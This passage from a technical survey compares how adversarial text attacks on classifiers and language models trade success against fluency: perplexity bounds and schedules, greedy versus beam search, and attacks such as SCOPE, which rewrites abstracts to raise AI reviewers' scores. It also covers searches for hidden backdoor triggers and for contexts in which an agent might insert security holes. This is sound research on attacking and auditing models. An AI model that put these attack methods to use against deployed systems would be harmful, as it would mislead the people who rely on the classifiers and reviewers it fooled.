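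A loosening schedule also works poorly with a rule that ends the search the first time a candidate crosses the bound, because greedy search tends to propose its most powerful edits first, when the bound is strictest. In the worked example, edit A would end the search before any words were changed.

### The same texts by another route

Let $F(B)$ be the set of edited texts that have a perplexity of at most $B$ and pass all the other constraints. As the bound never exceeds its final value $B_T$,

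$$F(B_t) \subseteq F(B_T) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Every text that the schedule allows is therefore also allowed by a fixed cap of $B_T$. A program that could check every text in $F(B_T)$ would not need a schedule, because it would succeed on every input where the schedule succeeds and could pick the most fluent success each time. Programs can't check every text, because a 20-word sentence with 50 possible substitutes for each word has about $10^{34}$ edited versions.

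This weakens the argument that hard inputs get more room. They get more room than under a fixed bound of 1.1, but no more than under a fixed bound of 1.5. If the schedule ends at a looser cap than the method it is compared with, the comparison will mostly measure the effect of the cap. Looser caps have large effects. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021), raising the limit on changed tokens from 10% to 50% reduced failures and increased perplexity.

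If a threshold schedule ends at the same perplexity cap as a fixed threshold, it changes only which edits the search makes and when it stops. The schedule rules out some sequences of edits that the search could have followed. A greedy search follows a single sequence, so ruling that one out may help or hurt, depending on what the search finds instead. Any gain in the naturalness of the final texts must come from earlier success or from edits that raise perplexity less.

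Other methods can also find the text that the schedule found in the worked example. A program with a fixed cap of 60 could rank the edits by their fall in confidence per nat. It would then make edits D, E, C and B in that order and flip the label at a perplexity of 59. A beam search that keeps the two best texts at each step would also find this text, because it keeps the version with edit B alongside the version with edit A.

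There is decent evidence that the route a search takes affects its result. *Searching for a Search Method* compares several search methods under identical constraints, none of which limits perplexity. The table gives some of the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. The perplexity figures cover only reviews on which every method succeeded, so methods that succeed on harder reviews don't skew the comparison.

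| Search method | Success rate | Queries per success | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 59.1% |
| Words ranked by importance | 33.2% | 187 | 43.5% |
| Greedy, all words considered at each step | 39.5% | 810 | 21.5% |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 42.7% | 5,546 | 20.1% |

Ranking the words once, as TextFooler does, raised perplexity about twice as much as a greedy search that reconsiders all the words at every step. It also changed nearly twice as many words, 6.5% against 3.4%. Widening the greedy search to a beam of eight added only 3.2 percentage points of success and took almost seven times as many queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of 60 edited texts, needed about 20,000 queries per success but succeeded on 47.2% of the reviews, so greedy search missed an allowed solution for at least 7.7% of them.

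Greedy search still misses solutions when the constraints are looser. When *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) relaxed the similarity thresholds, greedy search succeeded on 84.6% of movie reviews and beam search with a width of eight succeeded on 90.2%. Both changed almost the same share of words. On natural language inference sentence pairs, the difference in success rate was only one percentage point.

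These gains show roughly how much a better search path can help, though a perplexity bound might create more dead ends than the constraints in these tests. They also provide a benchmark for threshold schedules. A schedule needs no extra texts in memory and few extra queries, so it would be useful even if it recovered only part of the gains from beam search.

### Undoing edits and starting again

A program can also undo unnecessary replacements after a greedy search. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attack a detector of machine-generated text by replacing important tokens one at a time until its classification changes. The program then restores each original token in turn, queries the detector, and keeps the original if the attack still works. This reduces over-perturbation but requires one additional query per changed token.

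Such pruning can't help a search that got stuck, because it starts from a successful text. It also doesn't necessarily lower perplexity. If a program has changed "an excellent film" to "a fine film", restoring only "excellent" gives "a excellent film". A program with a perplexity bound should therefore check it again after each restoration.

Another option is to run the whole search under a strict fixed bound and, if it fails, restart from the original text with a looser one. Iterative deepening works the same way, repeating a search with a larger depth limit each time. With bounds of 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60, the last run is identical to a search with a fixed cap of 60. If the search makes no random choices and has enough queries, restarting therefore succeeds whenever the fixed cap does. Changing the bound within a single search does not guarantee this.

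Restarting also handles the earlier problem cases. It finds "a fine film" by the run with a bound of 56. When a single edit flips the label at a perplexity of 50, restarting returns a text with a perplexity of at most 52. But it doesn't solve the original worked example. The four edits that add little perplexity need a bound of at least 59, and in the run with a bound of 60 the greedy search takes edit A and gets stuck again. Restarting is probably better for keeping easy inputs fluent, while a schedule within one search is aimed more directly at the greedy trap.

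### Thresholds that tighten

Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, use thresholds that become stricter. Their program, MuCoCO, generates text with chosen properties, such as a formal version of an informal sentence. For each position in the text it stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it adjusts these probabilities over 100 steps. It solves

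$$\text{minimise } -\log p(y \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(y) \le \epsilon_i,$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the new text and each $f_i$ measures how far $y$ is from having one of the chosen properties. The thresholds $\epsilon_i$ apply to formality and similarity of meaning. They don't apply to perplexity, because fluency is part of the objective.

For formality, $f$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the label "formal". Its threshold stays at 10 until step 40, falls linearly to 0.69 by step 80, and stays there. A threshold of 10 corresponds to a minimum probability of only 0.00005, which almost any text meets, while 0.69 corresponds to 0.5. Because the threshold is logarithmic, most of the increase in the minimum probability comes late, and at step 70 the minimum is still only about 0.05.

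Kumar and colleagues introduced the schedule because, in early experiments, the text quickly met the constraints but read badly. The program had in effect produced adversarial text by accident, since the easiest way to satisfy a neural classifier is often to exploit its mistakes. At the start, the thresholds are so loose that every constraint holds, and the program only tries to make the text probable. As the thresholds tighten, the program has to change the fluent text to meet the constraints too.

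An automatic grammar check accepted 93% of the outputs generated with constraints on both formality and meaning, compared with 91% for the same base model without constraints. A separate classifier rated 92% of the constrained outputs as formal, up from 78% without constraints. These results suggest that the method as a whole works well, but they don't isolate the effect of the threshold schedule, because every constrained run used it.

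Although these thresholds tighten and the perplexity bound in the worked example loosens, both approaches put fluency first and give the other goal more influence later. The limited evidence from MuCoCO therefore supports a loosening perplexity bound more than a tightening one.

Other techniques besides a schedule can protect against garbled text. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes a later method that adjusts token embeddings directly. In preliminary experiments, most of the solutions that scored well were garbled, so the method now moves each embedding to that of the nearest real token after every step. It also adds random noise that shrinks over time, so that the search explores widely at first and settles later.

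### Starting rough and becoming fluent

A tightening perplexity bound might instead start at 3 times the original perplexity and fall to 1.5 times, allowing rough text early in the search as long as later edits repair it. This would help with cases like "an fine film". ATO-TwoPhase, the translation method described earlier, takes a similar approach without an explicit bound.

The program has to check each success against the final perplexity bound, not the current one. In the worked example, where the bound falls from 120 to 60 over four edits, the search makes edits A and B and flips the label at a perplexity of 67, when the bound is 90. If the program stopped there, it would return a text above the final bound, and any advantage over a fixed bound of 60 would come from exceeding that limit.

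A search that lets perplexity rise temporarily needs a way to bring it back down. Most greedy searches look only for edits that affect the tested model, and all the methods in *Searching for a Search Method* can change each word at most once. A search with both restrictions can't undo an edit that raises perplexity.

Some attacks that receive only the model's chosen label, without a confidence score, also begin with rough text. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "outside-in" strategy, in which the attack starts with a heavily altered text and gradually brings it closer to the original. Its own attack works from the inside out, starting with the original and looking for a small group of words that the model's answer depends on, such as "great" and "character" in one movie review. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms.

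With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack and HyGloadAttack, an outside-in program, both succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp reviews against BERT, but PivotAttack changed 1.0% of the words and HyGloadAttack changed 2.1%. On movie reviews, PivotAttack succeeded more often (47.5% versus 41.3%) and changed a similar share of words. This is only weak evidence against starting with a rough text, because the two programs differ in many other ways. The results do fit the idea that a program with few queries may run out of them before it finishes the repairs.

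### A limit that depends on the remaining queries

PivotAttack also has a limit that changes during the search. It applies to the share of words changed and not to perplexity:

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\; h_{\text{base}} + \frac{B_{\text{rm}}}{L}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{rm}}$ is the number of queries remaining and $L$ is the number of words in the text. One might expect a program to accept rougher text as it runs out of queries, but this formula does the opposite. As $B_{\text{rm}}$ falls, $h$ either stays at $h_{\max}$ or falls towards $h_{\text{base}}$, so the limit tightens.

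With 100 queries and the paper's base rate of 0.1, the second term in the formula starts at 85% for a Yelp review of average length, 133 words. It falls to 25% when 20 queries remain and to 10% when none remain. For a movie review of average length, 18 words, the term is still above 100% with 20 queries left, so the limit is $h_{\max}$ for most of the search. The paper's list of settings doesn't include a value for $h_{\max}$. If $h_{\max}$ were 40%, the limit for the movie review would start to fall only when about five queries remained.

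Liang and colleagues tested the changing limit against a fixed limit of 10%, using a recurrent neural network as the target.

| Dataset | Limit | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Changing | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | Fixed at 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Movie reviews | Changing | 50.6% | 5.1% |
| Movie reviews | Fixed at 10% | 47.2% | 4.8% |

The changing limit never goes below 10%, so it always allows at least as many edits as the fixed one. Its extra successes on movie reviews may therefore come from reviews that needed a second changed word, rather than from the tightening. On an 18-word review, the fixed limit allows one changed word, because two would be 11%, while the changing limit allows more until the very end. If the extra successes changed about 11% of the words, they would raise the average from 4.8% to about 5.2%, close to the reported 5.1%.

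The same explanation doesn't work for Yelp, where the extra successes make up a seventh of the total. If the looser limit produced them, each should have more than 10% of its words changed, and they alone would bring the average to about 1.4%. That is the entire reported figure, so the other successes would have to have no changed words. Unless the average includes failed attacks, something else probably contributed to the difference, perhaps random variation between runs. Neither result shows whether tightening the limit over time helps.

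### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to directly compare fixed, loosening and tightening perplexity limits. Recent attacks still use fixed thresholds. Chen and colleagues combine their perplexity limit with a minimum similarity of 0.85, and the attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) stops when similarity drops below a set value.

A fair test of a schedule would change only the intermediate bounds and keep the search method, inputs, allowed edits, query budget and final cap the same. It should report the success rate, the number of changed words and readers' ratings of naturalness, because a schedule can lower perplexity at one point in the search and still end with more edits. It should also include two searches with a fixed cap: a small beam search and a greedy search that ranks edits by their effect per nat. If either did as well with the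 same number of queries, there would be little reason to add a schedule.

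## Experiments on success, fluency and over-perturbation

Without a direct comparison of perplexity schedules, the best evidence comes from experiments that change another part of a search and measure the effect on both its success and its text. Researchers have varied how many words a program may edit, whether it penalises awkward text, how similar the result must be to the original and how long an attacking model trains. Two of these experiments date from 2021 and used classifiers that are now very old. Later ones target large language models, and some check much more strictly whether the text keeps its meaning.

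### Allowing more edits

*Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* presents CLOSS, a program that looks for a small set of replacements that flips a classifier's label. CLOSS is meant to explain the classifier, so the new label may be correct for the new text, whereas it would be wrong for a valid adversarial text. The tests used 1,000 movie reviews of up to 100 words and the QNLI dataset, in which a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. The targets were BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, and GPT-2 was the reference model.

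This paper, the source of the earlier result on looser caps, plots perplexity against failure rate with the share of changed tokens capped at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. With looser caps, the methods compared with CLOSS also failed less often and produced text with higher average perplexity.

This doesn't necessarily mean that a looser cap spoiled texts that were fine before. A program that stops at its first success makes the same three changes to an easy review whether the cap is 15% or 50%. Raising the cap adds results from harder inputs, which need more edits and push up the average. Most texts were also nowhere near the cap. With a limit of 15%, CLOSS changed only 3.1% of the tokens in the reviews whose RoBERTa label it flipped, and TextFooler changed 6.3%. (CLOSS also uses the cap to decide how many positions to consider, so its easy texts could change somewhat.)

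Loosening a perplexity bound, by contrast, lets a greedy search choose a more awkward edit at the first step, as with edit A in the worked example, so easy texts can get worse too. The plot is therefore only indirect evidence about perplexity bounds.

The same paper also reports results for three attacks with and without their usual constraints on meaning and grammar. The table gives those for RoBERTa under the 15% cap. BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model, and PWWS takes them from a thesaurus.

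| Task | Attack | Failures with constraints | Failures without | Perplexity with constraints | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | BAE | 69.4% | 16.6% | 110 | 107 |
| Reviews | PWWS | 14.6% | 12.1% | 96 | 102 |
| Reviews | TextFooler | 22.3% | 12.7% | 92 | 94 |
| QNLI | BAE | 34.6% | 6.8% | 94 | 104 |
| QNLI | PWWS | 22.7% | 16.0% | 95 | 107 |
| QNLI | TextFooler | 19.4% | 7.4% | 90 | 101 |

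With the BERT results included, removing the constraints reduced failures in all twelve comparisons and raised perplexity in eleven, by 2% to 13%. Some of that rise may again come from harder inputs. None of these constraints limits perplexity directly, so they probably held it down by excluding ungrammatical swaps. They increased failures by very different amounts. On movie reviews, they quadrupled BAE's failures without making its text more fluent.

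*ProTransformer* (2024) later varied such caps to test a defence. It used TextFooler to attack ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on news stories, under different limits on the share of changed words and on similarity. The paper reports that its modified classifier consistently resisted the attack better than the ordinary one, so the advantage didn't depend on a single choice of limit.

### Better search and better candidates

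Success and fluency don't always conflict. CLOSS has two unusual parts, and its developers removed each in turn. One is latent optimisation, which adjusts the text's embeddings towards the new label before a language model proposes replacements. The other estimates each replacement's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the replacement contributes in combination with others, so that the program can try the most valuable ones first. These are the results for movie reviews and RoBERTa:

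| Version | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 |
| Without latent optimisation | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 |
| Without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 |

For both classifiers on both tasks, latent optimisation improved success but reduced fluency, while Shapley values improved both, because a program that can identify which edits work together needs fewer of them. Some over-perturbation therefore results from poor search, and a program can reduce it without a stricter limit. However, CLOSS averaged 558 queries per review, about twice as many as TextFooler.

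Eight people also ranked the grammar of three edited versions of each of 100 short reviews. CLOSS had an average rank of 1.54, and BERT-Attack, which uses a masked language model, had 1.68. HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradients and doesn't account for fluency, came last with 2.50. Over the full set of reviews, the average perplexity was 99 for CLOSS, 120 for BERT-Attack and 129 for HotFlip. These perplexities matched the order of the human rankings but barely reflected how much worse HotFlip's grammar was.

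The choice of candidate words also affects fluency. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) combines a new search with a step that reduces the number of modified words. It reports lower perplexity and fewer grammar errors than rival attacks, and attributes this mainly to using candidate words that both a semantic dictionary and a masked language model suggest.

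### Dropping the fluency penalty

Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 classifier that sorts news stories by topic, with and without the fluency penalty, and kept every other setting the same. They show the results for two stories. One reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. With the penalty, the Commission became "The eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona. Without it, the headline read "Turkey a step closer to Uber", and the story mentioned the "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Both versions changed the classifier's label from world news to business.

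The penalty clearly improved the grammar in these two stories, but two are too few to measure its average effect, and the paper gives no perplexity figures for either version. The penalty can't have reduced the attack's success by much. With it, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 news stories from 94.8% to 6.6%, so removing it could have lowered accuracy by at most another 6.6 percentage points.

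Fluent text wasn't always valid either. In a natural language inference test, the first sentence said that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available. The attack changed the second sentence from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be correct for the new sentence.

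This comparison is more direct evidence about perplexity limits than the CLOSS plot, because the penalty uses the same quantity as a perplexity bound. But it only compares using a penalty with using none. Thompson and colleagues later tried a range of penalty weights, though they were searching for text that activates parts of a model.

### Loosening a similarity threshold

More recent experiments tend to vary a similarity threshold, which rejects candidates as a perplexity bound does, but based on meaning instead of fluency. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model rates the edited text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. A higher threshold keeps the text closer to the original, but the attacking model has a limited number of rounds to meet it, so the success rate can fall.

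Loosening the similarity threshold doesn't always help much. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that try to reduce the confidence a language model states in its answers. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 on a set of medical questions made most attacks only marginally more effective. The researchers had chosen these questions because the attacks worked least well on them, so the threshold was probably not the main obstacle. Loosening a perplexity limit would presumably help just as little if the available edits had little effect on the model.

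Some programs use a quick similarity check during the search and leave a stricter test of meaning to the end. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reword questions about a document so that a language model gives an answer the document doesn't support. Their word-swapping programs produce thousands of candidates, too many for the strict test, so they filter them by the similarity of sentence embeddings. A language model then judges whether the old and new questions imply each other, and only questions that pass can count as successes. Stricter limits can greatly reduce an attack's success rate, as Morris and colleagues found when they set their thresholds to match human judgements.

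The main experiment consisted of fifteen tests, one for each pairing of five small open models with three sets of 100 questions. The table gives the average success rate across the tests after the strict check, and the median of the fifteen perplexity figures.

| Method | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement guided by gradients | 11% | 695 |
| Synonym replacement | 2% | 233 |
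| Rewriting with feedback from a judge | 21% | 73 |
| Rewriting guided by the target's probabilities | 34% | 99 |

(A fifth method adds up to three tokens to the question instead of rewording it. Its success rate was higher still, but Sharma and colleagues don't consider it strictly comparable.)

Programs that rewrote whole questions had more successes than those that swapped words, and they produced far more fluent text. Part of the gap in success is probably because the rewriting programs tested meaning during the search, while the word-swapping programs applied the strict test only at the end. A perplexity bound of 200 would mostly block the weaker attacks, because it would exclude a typical word-swapped question but allow a typical rewritten one.

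Some bad examples passed even the strict check. In one that was counted as a success, a question about the "total number of shares" became one about the "total number per share". The model replied that it could not answer, which seems reasonable.

### Stopping when similarity falls

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* describes an attack that uses a similarity threshold as a stopping rule. The attack receives only the target's labels, not its confidence scores, so it uses a substitute model trained on 50 texts to choose its edits. It replaces important words with synonyms one at a time, and stops when the substitute's label changes or when the similarity between the original and edited text, computed from sentence embeddings, drops to 0.94 or below. It then submits the edited text to the target. With one query per text, the attack changed GPT-4o's label for 40.8% of tweets and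 32.0% of movie reviews, and GPT-4.1's label for 50.3% and 50.8%.

The paper has a diagram showing how text could drift too far without the similarity threshold, but its ablations don't include the attack without the threshold, so the amount of over-perturbation it prevents is unknown. The printed formula also returns the first text that falls below the threshold instead of the last one above it, so some final texts may have a similarity below 0.94.

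The paper measures what happens when the search aims further from the original text. The program sorts texts and their labels into clusters and pushes each text towards the cluster most distant in meaning. As the number of clusters increased from two to three to four, the average success rate against the two GPT models rose from 38.0% to 43.5% to 50.4%, while average similarity fell from 0.976 to 0.970 to 0.947. Average similarity with four clusters was barely above the threshold, so the stopping rule probably ended many of those searches, but probably few of the searches with two or three clusters.

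Stopping at the first success is also riskier when a program relies on a substitute model, because an edit that only just flips the substitute's label may leave the target's label unchanged. Guo and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested texts written against GPT-2 on other classifiers. They gave similarity of meaning a weight of 50, 20 or 10 in the search objective. Lower weights produced more aggressive edits, which worked better on the other classifiers and needed fewer queries to reach the same accuracy. Some apparent over-perturbation on the substitute may therefore be necessary for success on the target. A perplexity stopping rule would have the same problem, but it would end different searches from a similarity rule, because a synonym can be close in meaning and still be very odd in its sentence, like "testify" for "show".

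### Stopping an attacking model's training

Some attacks train a model to write adversarial text instead of running a new search for each input, so over-perturbation can build up during training. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, start with a model that paraphrases text in five languages and train it to reduce a classifier's confidence in the correct label. They report that longer training makes the attack stronger and the text worse, though they give no figures for this trend.

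To decide when to stop, they let the model write 16 new versions of each validation text after every 24 batches of training and average the score

$$7v + 0.75s - l - 0.6D.$$

Here $v$ is the fall in the classifier's confidence, $s$ is the similarity to the original and $l$ is the fall in confidence that the text is still in the original language. Training ends after 12 checks in a row without improvement. The last term, $D$, measures how far the model has drifted from the paraphraser it started as. For a new text $x'$ of $T$ tokens, it averages

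$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_g(x' \mid x) - \log p_{g^*}(x' \mid x)\right],$$

where $g$ is the model in training and $g^*$ is the original paraphraser. This is the logarithm of a ratio of two perplexities, with the original paraphraser's on top. If the new model writes text that the old one would find very surprising, $D$ is high.

The weights heavily favour attack strength. A further fall of 0.1 in the classifier's confidence adds 0.7 to the score, enough to offset a 3.2-fold rise in the perplexity ratio. Roth and colleagues set the weights partly by judging sample texts themselves, so another team might reasonably stop much earlier. The rule also works on averages, so unlike a perplexity bound, it guarantees nothing about any single text.

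They do vary a fluency limit when they evaluate the finished attack. An attack counts as a success only if its text reaches minimum scores for similarity, language and fluency. The fluency score is a log-likelihood from another language model, with a limit of −9 or −11. If this is an average per token, as is usual for such scores, the looser limit of −11 allows a perplexity 7.4 times as high. The plotted success rates are higher with the looser limit. Since the program applies both limits after the attack, the comparison doesn't show how well a search could do within them.

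The published examples suggest that even the strict limit allows poor text. For "I love that it keeps the wine cold", the new model produced "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!", with a fluency score of −7.63. A rival search produced "I not love that it keeps the wine cold", which scored −7.11. This second output is ungrammatical and reverses the meaning, yet it got the better fluency score and a similarity score of 0.96.

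A model can also learn to exploit gaps in its constraints. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), a paraphrasing model learned to add punctuation and to end a film review with "but why?" The researchers added constraints to stop it from using very short sentences and linking phrases that introduce a contrast, but they allowed its other changes. A perplexity bound probably wouldn't have stopped "but why?" because the phrase is ordinary English.

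### Searching within a perplexity bound

SCOPE, the program by Chen and colleagues, enforces a perplexity bound during its search. It rewrites only the abstract of each paper to try to raise the AI reviewer's score. It rejects any version that breaks the limits given earlier (at most 1.2 times the original perplexity and a similarity of at least 0.85) and writes another. These checks come before the reviewer sees the text, so rejected versions use no queries. After each review, the program either adds to a strategy that worked or switches to a new one, and it finally returns the highest-scoring version.

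In a test on 300 papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, most reviewers lowered their scores more often than they raised them after a single rewrite from a fixed template. Repeated attempts on 93 of these papers gave a very different result. The next table shows the share of papers whose score rose minus the share whose score fell. The last column is for a simpler method that only paraphrases the abstract.

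| AI reviewer | SCOPE, 1 version | SCOPE, 3 versions | SCOPE, 10 versions | Paraphrasing, 10 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | +15.1% | +38.7% | +58.1% | +41.9% |
| OpenReviewer | −6.5% | +23.7% | +46.2% | +35.5% |
| TreeReview | −4.3% | +22.6% | +50.5% | +29.0% |

Much of the gain comes from having more attempts. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, the best of ten would still usually beat the original. The gap between SCOPE and paraphrasing better measures what the strategies add. The gap in average score was statistically significant for SEA and TreeReview but not for OpenReviewer.

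Chen and colleagues also report that, with the single rewrites, papers with low initial scores tended to gain and papers with high ones tended to lose. They rule out regression to the mean because the reviewers always gave the same output for the same input. But regression could still occur if a score depends partly on accidents of wording. Some low-scoring papers would then have been unlucky in their wording, and almost any rewrite would tend to help them.

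The rewritten abstracts seem to have been natural enough. In a check with 21 readers and six pairs of abstracts, 88.9% of the answers were that both versions had the same core content, and readers found the new versions about as suitable for a formal paper as the originals. Validity is less certain, because one of the six strategies is to have the language model exaggerate the paper's novelty and impact, and an exaggerated abstract can still have the same core content.

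These results show that a search can sway AI reviewers within a fairly tight perplexity bound. They don't show what the bound contributed, because it stayed at 1.2 throughout. The bound may also have been easy to satisfy. A language model writes the new abstracts, so they are probably fluent from the start, and one strategy adds detail, which can lower perplexity if the added words are predictable. Running the same search with bounds of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, and counting the rejected versions each time, would show whether the bound made any difference.

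## Experiments on fluent inputs that activate model features

Unlike SCOPE's developers, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have varied the pressure towards fluency widely. Most of their searches start from random tokens instead of an existing text. These searches have no original meaning to preserve, so it is easier to see how much effect is lost when the text is made more fluent.

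### Why natural inputs matter

A language model computes many internal values, called activations, as it processes text. A feature is a part of the model, such as a single artificial neuron or a weighted combination of many, whose activation rises for a particular kind of text. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large text collection and read the passages that activate the feature most. This method misses triggers that are rare in the collection. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) note in *ADAPT* that it can also mislead when two things tend to occur together. If most passages on a topic are in German, for example, they may not show whether the feature responds to the topic or the language.

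The alternative is to search for text that activates the feature as strongly as possible. Without pressure towards fluency, this search usually produces gibberish, which may be hard to interpret.

Safety researchers also want to find ordinary situations in which a model behaves badly. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) imagine an AI agent that behaves well in one context but would insert a security hole into code in a related one. They want a method that finds the second context before the agent encounters it, and wrote that no approach worked yet. They also want to exclude jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat a model's safety training, because a model vulnerable to them can produce bad output without misbehaving in any interesting sense. Natural text is more useful here partly because it is more likely to occur when people use the model, as Graham, Stevinson and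 colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextBench*.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues, whose fluency penalty came up earlier, call their search Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It maintains a population of eight prompts, one for each of eight fluency weights.

1. *Start.* The program fills each prompt with 12 random tokens.
2. *Shortlist.* For every position in every prompt, it uses gradients to estimate which tokens would most improve the combined score for activation and fluency. It shortlists 512 of them.
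3. *Edit.* It makes 32 copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy with a shortlisted one. This gives 256 candidates.
4. *Select.* It measures the activation and perplexity of all the candidates. For each weight, it keeps the candidate with the best combined score, even if the same candidate wins for several weights.
5. *Restart.* Every 30 rounds, it draws a fluency weight at random from a middle range, keeps only the best prompt for that weight and discards the others.

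A run lasts 300 rounds and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card. The method uses restarts because the search often gets stuck. Each restart makes the results worse at first, but ten rounds later they are typically much better at every level of fluency.

All eight weights share the same pool of candidates, so a rough prompt kept for a low weight can be edited into a fluent one that scores best for a high weight. This helps the search get past some dead ends. In the earlier film review, a low weight could keep "an fine film" until another edit turned it into "a fine film". Sharing candidates helps less when the search has to replace both tokens of a two-token word. Changing either token alone makes the text much less fluent and may not raise the activation at all, so the resulting prompt may not score best for any weight.

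### A frontier instead of a bound

EPO returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that cannot gain activation without losing fluency. A prompt $t$ is on the frontier if the search found no other prompt $t'$ with

$$f(t') \ge f(t) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{PPL}(t') \le \text{PPL}(t),$$

where $f$ is the activation and at least one of the inequalities is strict.

Thompson and colleagues studied the open language model Pythia-12B and also used it as their reference model. For one neuron in layer 17, the most fluent prompt on the frontier, "STV is the best format on TV, the radio and", has a perplexity of 30 and an activation of 0.13. "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or" has a perplexity of 94 and an activation of 3.03. The strongest prompt, "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", raises the activation only to 3.62, at a perplexity of 7,854.

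A perplexity bound of 100 would have been a good choice for this neuron. The next table shows how the same bound would have worked for all six neurons that Thompson and colleagues tested, with one run each.

| Layer of the neuron | Highest activation with perplexity below 100 | Highest activation overall | Perplexity of the strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
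| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

The bound would have kept 84% of the highest activation in layer 17 but only 6% in layer 7. A slightly looser bound of 112 would have raised the layer 7 activation from 0.22 to 1.98. The main argument for computing the whole frontier and then choosing a point on it is that nobody could have known this before the search.

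The published lists may leave out some useful prompts, though, because they include only prompts that have the best combined score in their list for some fluency weight. They would omit a prompt like candidate B in the earlier example, which a bound can select but no weight can. The layer 7 neuron may well have a better prompt just below 100 than its list shows.

A frontier from a single run is also a rough estimate. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times, from different random starts, on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a perplexity below about 150. Some of the differences between neurons in the table could therefore be due to chance.

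These runs revealed responses that a text collection would probably have missed. The neuron also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and especially strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Prompts with a perplexity of about 55 activated it more than any comparable passage in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

That advantage did not always hold. In a test on 350 random directions inside the model, EPO achieved higher activations than a scan of 100 million tokens when its prompts had no perplexity limit, but the scan did slightly better when they were limited to a perplexity of about 400. Much of EPO's advantage in this test therefore came from unnatural, high-perplexity text.

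The right amount of fluency also depends on the goal. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, tried to activate two unrelated features on the same word, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. They succeeded only after giving the fluency penalty a very low weight. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find short prompts that steer a model away from traits such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They report results along the whole frontier instead of setting a threshold, but they still have to choose which prompts to focus on, and they concentrate on those from the middle.

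### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built a benchmark of 715 tasks to compare methods of this kind. In 205 of them, a program must activate a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, ideally with one concept each. In another 500, the program may rewrite one sentence of a short story to change the word that the model predicts later. The last ten use models trained to behave abnormally when a hidden trigger appears, and the program must find the trigger.

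The benchmark measures elicitation by the feature's activation or by how far the model's preference shifts towards the target word. For fluency, it considers only outputs with a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100 and compares the strongest of these. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, and the upper limit is meant to exclude gibberish. But the upper limit is very loose. Thompson and colleagues regard short prompts as reasonably ordinary up to a perplexity of about 400, and even "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA" would pass, with a perplexity of 7,854. The two teams used different reference models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

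Graham and colleagues also added two extensions to EPO, both of which change several tokens at once to escape dead ends.

- **EPO-Assist** shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds. GPT-4o writes more grammatical versions and some new variations, which then join the population.
- **EPO-Inpainting** works every 15 rounds. It freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

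The table gives the results within the permitted perplexity range for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Activations are scaled so that 1 equals the activation from the passage in a text collection that activates the feature most strongly. EPO extends GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an older method that has no fluency penalty.

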